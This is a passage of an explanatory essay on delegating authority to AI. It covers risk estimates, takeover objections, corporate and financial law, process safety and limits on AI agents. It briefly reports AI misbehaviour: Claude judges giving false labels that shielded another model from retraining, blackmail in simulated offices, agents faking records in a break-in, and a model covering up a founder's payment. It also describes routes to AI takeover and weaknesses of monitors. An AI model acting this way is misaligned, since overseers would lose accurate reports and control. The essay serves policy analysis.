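Newer estimates vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the result of one question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects recent estimates by people who work or have worked at AI companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race to build superintelligence, quotes two older estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes how AI models answered the 2023 survey question.

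| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction within ten years | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction, no date | About 50% |
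| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | A catastrophic outcome | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation | 10% to 25% |
| 241 language models | The same question as the AI researchers | 10% |

The answers depend heavily on who is asked. The 59 leaders were attending a summit on existential risk, and the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of around 50% before the event began. Almost all the language models named loss of control as the most likely cause, but they learned from what people have written, so their answers are not independent evidence.

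None of these figures isolates the danger of delegating authority to AI, and they concern far worse events than forecasters usually consider. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, and the median superforecaster at 70%. A disaster of that size would be much closer in scale to the Bhopal gas leak than to humans losing control to AI.

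### Objections and replies

People have kept power over existing software, even though it is far better than they are at many tasks. Carlsmith argues that an AI that seeks power would be different, because existing software fails passively. He compares such failures to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up, whereas an AI that seeks power would also try to spread and to outwit the people trying to stop it.

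Ajeya Cotra, quoted by AI Impacts, compares people to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must choose an adult to run it. He could not tell from interviews and trial periods which candidates had his interests at heart. The comparison somewhat understates people's advantages, because they design the AI systems and can test them thousands of times. But the tests are less useful if the systems recognise them, as many models do.

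Varied AI systems could also keep one another in check. Carlsmith agrees that a world with power-seeking AI would have much better defences than today's, including AI systems that people had made safe. Rival misaligned systems might also get in each other's way. This is the best reason to doubt a sudden takeover, but it depends on the systems being really different. Two models from different companies may have learned the same bad habits from similar training, and copies of one model may cover for each other. In Lynch and colleagues' tests, some Claude judges gave false labels that protected another Claude model from retraining. To guard against this, a firm would need monitors with different origins and people who can understand what they report.

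If AI improves gradually, people should notice misaligned systems while they are still weak, and respond. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher Carlsmith quotes, argued that people would not keep building systems that failed in horrible and confusing ways. Carlsmith was less hopeful, because noticing a problem doesn't solve it, more capable systems would be better at hiding their misalignment, and some companies would accept the risk to stay ahead. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, yet the climate is still warming. But people have held back from human cloning, and nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors.

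Events have partly supported both sides. Blackmail in simulated offices and the Hugging Face break-in were early warnings, as Garfinkel expected. But AI companies have since released stronger models, which fits Christiano's 2023 prediction that people would not give up language models even if one threatened to murder a user's family.

A final objection is that a capable enough AI would not need anyone to put it in charge of a company. It could take power from inside the laboratory that built it, by hacking, persuading people and inventing things. Christiano accepts that this becomes more likely if AI improves very fast, since there would be little time for it to spread through the economy. If AI took power this way, limits on AI chief executives and fund managers would do little to prevent it.

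Even then, some delegation would probably come first. In one scenario in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an AI earns executives' trust by making research breakthroughs, and the company keeps relying on it despite a conflict between the leadership and its safety team. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden takeover to Chile's 1973 coup, which came six months after President Salvador Allende's coalition increased its share of the vote to 44%. The officers did not need to be cleverer than Allende, because the state had already given them its weapons. The less an AI's abilities exceed those of people, the more it needs power that people have already given it, so delegated authority matters most for systems that are very capable but not overwhelmingly so.

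### People who use AI to seize power

The same institutions could also serve a small group of people. Tom Davidson and his colleagues argued in a 2025 report that this danger is comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. In their scenario, superhuman AI obeys its controllers, who use it to seek power. In the February 2026 survey, 43 of the 59 leaders wanted people working on existential risk to put more resources into this problem.

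Seizing power normally takes many people, and any of them can refuse or warn others. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a small group with highly advanced AI could do without most of them. A chief executive whose accountants, lawyers and engineers were all AI agents would have few human colleagues who could object. A group that also controlled a fund could buy votes and allies, and one that controlled automated factories could make weapons. An AI company could also gain power without plotting to, if a government came to depend on the company's systems for critical work.

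*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that armies and bureaucracies made up of loyal AI would make coups easier, and that a small economic lead could become permanent dominance. If two economies follow the same path and both double every year, one that is a year ahead will always be twice as large. The lead grows if growth speeds up, for example if each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

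| Years since the leader started | Leader's size | Size of a rival one year behind | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 times |
| 6 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.4 times |
| 7 | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| 7.5 | 16 | 5.7 | 2.8 times |
| 7.75 | 32 | 6.7 | 4.8 times |

Real growth would run into shortages of energy, land and equipment long before it had doubled many times in this pattern. The leader would also have to keep its technology secret, and its rivals could respond with force while they were still strong enough.

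Making AI more obedient reduces the danger of a misaligned takeover but can increase the danger that delegation disempowers people, because an AI that always follows its owner's instructions is useful to dictators as well as honest managers. The safest agent would openly refuse a seriously illegal order and do nothing more, as Lynch and colleagues recommend. Some current models don't behave this way. In their test, for example, DeepSeek V4 covered up the founder's payment to himself.

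## Legal duties and technical limits on delegated authority

An owner cannot count on an AI agent to refuse an illegal or reckless order, so some protection has to come from outside the agent. Some laws make a particular person answerable for a decision, which helps only if that person understands the decision and can stop it. Other protections block the action itself. For example, a broker's computer can reject every order above $1 million, whether a person, an AI or a faulty program sent it.

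### Human directors

Company law relies mostly on people who can be held accountable. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company. The business must be managed "by or under the direction of" the board, so directors can leave daily management to others. Only directors can sit on a committee that exercises the board's powers, so an AI cannot. The section on officers, such as the chief executive, has no natural-person rule. A board could therefore let an AI make nearly all of a chief executive's decisions, but it could not make an AI a director.

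Directors have reason to be careful because shareholders can sue them. Delaware's courts expect a board to have some system that brings serious problems to its attention. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a shareholder's suit go ahead against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products had killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

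This pressure weakens when directors rely on an AI. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on its officers and employees, or on any other "person" they reasonably consider expert and chose with care. An AI is not a legal person, so a director who acted on its advice alone might not be protected, but probably would be if a human finance chief presented the AI's forecast as the finance department's report. A second AI that audited the first would also give the board a monitoring system on paper, even if the two were copies of one model.

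The UK's *Companies Act 2006* requires at least one human director but lets other companies fill the remaining seats, so an AI that ran one of those companies could in effect act as a director alongside the human. Parliament passed a near-total ban on such corporate directors in 2015, but it has not taken effect, according to the law firm Burness Paull. British directors must also exercise independent judgement, so a director who signed whatever an AI proposed would breach a legal duty, though somebody would have to notice and take the director to court to enforce it.

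### AI in the boardroom

AI has mostly joined boards as an adviser. Fortune (2024) reported that the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC gave an AI called Aiden Insight a place at board meetings in 2024 as a non-voting observer. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group adopted a "board bot" that reads confidential papers and prepares agendas but has no vote, according to BasisPoint Insight's *Can a Machine Fulfil a Director's Fiduciary Duty*.

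Kazakhstan's state investment fund has gone further. Samruk-Kazyna (2025) announced that SKAI, a neural network that analyses board decisions going back to 2008, had become an independent director with voting rights. A 2026 draft document on the Hong Kong stock exchange (HKEX) website describes SKAI only as an additional member on a pilot basis, alongside six people including the prime minister. With one vote in seven, SKAI can decide a question only when the six people split evenly. It probably has more influence through the analysis it gives them than through its vote.

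### Companies without people

Software may be able to control a company without a seat on its board. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, the law professor Shawn Bayern (2014) pointed out that Bitcoin lets software hold and spend money without a bank, and suggested that a limited liability company (LLC) could give such software a legal form. An LLC's owners, called members, write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. In Bayern's scheme, a person forms an LLC, writes an agreement that commits it to do whatever a certain program decides, and then withdraws. The LLC then has no members but can still own property, sign contracts and sue.

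No law has to recognise the software as a person. Bayern (2016) argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any observable state of an algorithm. Häusermann, writing from the standpoint of Swiss law in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, describes the result as de facto legal personhood in certain US states.

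The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that Bayern had read the LLC statutes more broadly than a court would accept. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for about three months, and lawyers dispute whether an operating agreement can override that rule. Bayern (2019) answered that the dispute makes little practical difference. An LLC could keep one human member who had promised by contract never to change the agreement, or thousands of members who could act only unanimously. One permissive state would be enough, because US courts generally govern a company's internal affairs by the law of the place where it was formed.

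Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, accepted the legal argument in 2018 and found it alarming. LoPucki expected such companies to be most successful in crime, where having no human controller to catch is an advantage. LoPucki also noted that governments often don't know who controls the companies they register.

A draft Delaware bill, the House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company", which an AI agent manages for a single owner. The owner, a person or a Delaware business, would have to put in a minimum amount of cash set by the state and top it up when it runs low. An owner that does so would not be liable for the company's debts, unless the owner used the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or let it do business that the owner should have known was outside its stated purpose.

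Courts often have to ask what a defendant knew and intended, which is difficult when the defendant is software. The bill presumes that an agent knows whatever it can work out from its abilities and training, and that it intended any consequence an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. A judge could dissolve a company that broke the law or ran short of capital.

Lawmakers will return to the bill in January 2027. According to Fasken's *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The “AI Corporation”* (2026), companies would first enter a trial scheme under a committee of state officials. Their agents would have to check each planned action against built-in limits and log what they did. These checks would stop a bad decision only if separate software enforced the limits and kept the log. An agent can misjudge its own actions, and some agents in the Hugging Face break-in faked their records.

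In a 2026 Fortune article, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, whose company Norm AI is working with the state, argued that a legal form for AI-run companies gives victims a defined entity from which to seek damages. The law professor David Hoffman called Delaware's plan "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about outsourcing liability, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*.

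To illustrate Hoffman's worry, suppose a company has $1 million, and its agent can take a gamble that earns $500,000 but has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of damage. The average damage is $1 million, twice the gain. But the owner can lose only the $1 million in the company, so the owner's average loss is $10,000 and the gamble looks very profitable to them.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a "non-human corporation" in June 2026. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that prison, the ultimate deterrent for a human executive, would not deter a machine. Milei replied that legal status would make such companies easier to govern, because the authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them (Daily Maverick, *The vexed spectre of awarding legal personhood to AI*, 2026).

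Accounts differ on whether the bill requires humans. It requires a human administrator, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, says it also requires a human promoter with unlimited liability, who would have far more to lose than the owner of a Delaware company. But researchers at the University of Buenos Aires read the original text as allowing boards made up only of AI agents, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. In August the governing party's leader in the Senate promised to require accountable humans, and the bill was still in the Senate in early October.

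### Trading limits and advisers' duties

Finance has the clearest examples of rules that block an action. Under the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, a broker that connects traders to a US exchange must check every order automatically before it gets there. The checks must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier ones. The broker has to keep control of the checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

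The SEC's market access rule still works if the trader, the manager and the chief executive all rely on the same AI, because a computer automatically checks each order against a preset limit. It fails if someone sets the limit too high or leaves it disconnected, as Knight Capital did. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. The rule would also fail if the AI that traded could change the limits. It offers little protection against bad investing, since a fund can lose half its money through orders that each pass every check.

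Trading halts give people time. For most large US shares, exchanges block trades more than 5% away from the average price of the previous five minutes, and pause trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds. The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, stops again at 13%, and closes for the day at 20%. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020. But if most investors used one AI model, the same sell orders could arrive when trading resumed.

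European firms that trade by algorithm must also have a "kill" function that cancels all their open orders at once, which would have been useful to Knight's staff.

Investment advisers in the US owe their clients duties of care and loyalty, whatever software they use. These duties deter bad decisions but don't block them, because clients usually sue after losing money. An adviser who blindly followed an AI could still be liable. But courts and regulators judge care partly by what other professionals do, so carelessness would become harder to prove if every adviser followed similar AI.

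Regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI agents. In 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive software. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act without human approval, exceed what the user meant to authorise, and take so many steps that their decisions are hard to trace. It left each firm to decide how to supervise its agents.

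### Process safety

A 1992 US federal rule covers plants that hold more than set quantities of dangerous chemicals. The owner must have a team study the hazards and repeat the study at least every five years. One member must be an employee with experience of that process, and another must know the method used for the study. Before any change other than a like-for-like replacement, the owner must record the technical reasons for it, its effect on safety and who has to authorise it. If Flixborough had required such a record, somebody would have had to explain why the pipe with two bends was strong enough.

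A hurried engineer could sign a convincing explanation written by an AI. The agent that raised the capacity of Schweidtmann's ammonia plant produced much of the paperwork for such a change without enlarging any pipes. The employee with experience of the process is a better safeguard than a signed explanation, because an AI cannot take that role and an operator may remember something the files leave out.

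The EU's Seveso III Directive adds a check from outside the company. The sites with the most dangerous chemicals must send the authorities a safety report, and inspectors normally visit them every year. The authorities must shut a site whose precautions are seriously deficient. This check is independent of the owner's AI, unless the authorities use the same model to review the reports.

Engineers' seals are a limited safeguard for chemical plants. American states license professional engineers, who may seal only work they have directed or closely supervised and can lose their licence for sealing anything else. But many states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's plant, so the design of a chemical process may not need a seal at all.

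Physical tests can check an AI's design without anyone having to trust the AI. Under the main American code, a manufacturer typically fills a new pressure vessel with water and raises it to 1.3 times its maximum working pressure while an inspector watches. A vessel that is too weak leaks or bursts, even if its design calculations seemed sound. But the test does not show whether the relief valve is large enough for a runaway reaction.

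### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but most of them do not yet apply. Companies that supply "high-risk" AI will have to manage its risks, keep logs and design it so that people can understand, override and stop it. Those who use it will have to assign competent people to oversee it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

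The list covers only part of the three jobs.

| Job | Generally high-risk | Generally not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Running a company | Hiring, dismissing, monitoring and allocating tasks to workers | Prices, contracts, mergers |
| Managing money | Scoring people's creditworthiness; pricing their life and health insurance | Choosing shares and bonds |
| Plants | Safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, or in products such as pressure equipment that need outside assessment | Drafting a plant design; tuning a process to save steam |

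An AI could therefore choose a factory's suppliers, manage its pension fund and design its next plant without triggering these duties. Where the duties do apply, they work only if the overseer is alert. The Act requires AI suppliers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but a warning does little to correct the approval habits described earlier.

### Limits an owner can set

Owners can limit an agent's authority without waiting for a law. Suppose an owner gives an agent a $100 million fund that may hold only listed shares and Treasury bills. The agent may not borrow, use derivatives or bet against shares. It may hold shares worth up to $60 million at current prices, with at most $12 million in one industry and $3 million in one company. It may trade up to $5 million of shares a day, within 1% of the market price. It cannot move money out of the account, and a person reviews its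 trades every Friday.

| What goes wrong | Limit that matters | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent trades as wastefully as it can for a week | $5 million a day, within 1% of the market price | $250,000 |
| One company collapses overnight | $3 million in one company | $3 million |
| One industry loses half its value | $12 million in one industry | $6 million |
| The market falls 34%, as in early 2020 | $60 million in shares | $20.4 million |
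| Every share becomes worthless | $60 million in shares | $60 million |

The most the agent could lose is $60 million. A rule to stop trading after a 5% loss would not lower that limit, because prices can fall much further overnight. Borrowing would raise it, because if the agent used the $100 million to hold $300 million of shares, a fall of one third would wipe out the fund. Losses on bets against shares have no limit, and a $3 million bet loses $12 million if the price rises to five times its starting level.

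The ban on moving money protects the most, because without it a misaligned agent, or a fraudster who had hijacked the agent, could send away the whole $100 million while staying within every trading limit. The broker or the bank that holds the assets should enforce all the limits, and the agent should not have the password to change them.

These limits cost money. If shares return five percentage points a year more than Treasury bills, holding $60 million in shares instead of $100 million gives up $2 million in an average year. Because of the daily cap, the agent also needs 12 trading days to sell everything in a crisis.

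A company owner can give an AI agent small permissions at first and expand them as it performs well. Thousands of correct refunds are good evidence that the agent can handle the next refund, but not that it can handle a $5 million contract. A clean record also can't rule out misalignment, so the owner should set a limit on the agent's authority that stays fixed regardless of its record.

Delays help with steps that nobody can undo. For example, a payment to a new recipient could wait two days, and should then lapse unless a person confirms it. If it goes through unless somebody objects, the owner is relying on staff to notice a problem.

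An owner who buys a plant's design and its safety review from separate suppliers can test how independent their mistakes are. Suppose engineers insert 100 faults into old designs, and two AI reviewers each miss 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, about four faults should get past both. If 15 do, the second reviewer adds little, and the owner needs a different one.

Finally, the owner can practise running the business without the AI. A firm could switch its agent off for one week each quarter and have people place the orders and pay the suppliers. Delaware's draft bill would require the owner of an AI-run company to manage the business itself until it appoints a replacement agent, which it must do within 30 days. An owner with no staff might be unable to run the business during that time.

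### Proposals for wider limits

The limits an owner sets on an AI mostly protect the owner, so some writers want laws that also protect everyone else. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes strict liability for developers of AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Strict liability means that a victim does not have to prove anyone was careless. Developers of more limited and controllable systems could earn an exemption, which would give them a reason to build, for example, a trading agent that can only trade.

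The proposal would miss some harm, such as that caused by Knight's trading program, which had little generality or intelligence. It also could not deter the worst harm, because a company cannot pay for damage greater than its wealth and no court could collect after a successful AI takeover. Aguirre therefore also wants hard caps on the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. These caps would apply before any harm occurred, but they would limit useful systems along with dangerous ones, and rival countries would have to accept them.

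Compulsory insurance would make the Delaware owner's gamble unprofitable. An insurer that covered the full $100 million would charge at least $1 million, more than the gamble earns, and would want to inspect the agent first. But insurers have almost no record of losses to base a price on, and they could not cover a catastrophe. Governments faced the same problem with nuclear power. The US requires operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, but caps their total liability.

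Licensing would require checks before harm occurs. Under Aguirre's plan, developers of the most capable systems would have to give extensive guarantees of safety and control before building or releasing them. A lighter version would require licences for firms that let AI agents act without routine review, much as states license engineers. Large firms could handle the paperwork more easily than small ones, and a licence for one model could be out of date within months.

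Harari's proposal to refuse AI agents legal personhood would be easier to write into law. Delaware's supporters argue that this would push AI businesses to offshore jurisdictions beyond American regulators' reach. Bayern's point that one permissive jurisdiction may be enough supports their argument, but it also means that Delaware's safeguards would bind only the companies that chose to register there. Delaware has a financial interest too. It collects about a third of its revenue from companies, and its secretary of state has cited the income that AI companies could bring.

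Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, oppose strict controls on who may build and use it. They argue that such controls would concentrate the technology in a few organisations and create single points of failure. They would rather make society better at absorbing accidents and attacks. Their argument is strong when harm is local and repairable, but much weaker for a toxic release or a permanent loss of control.

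Limits on AI can also lead to deaths. If AI reviewers could have prevented a tenth of the 82 major accidents that Taylor counted, a ban on AI in safety work would have let about eight of them happen. A narrower rule that let an AI check any design for faults, but not give final approval to its own designs, would keep most of the safety benefit.
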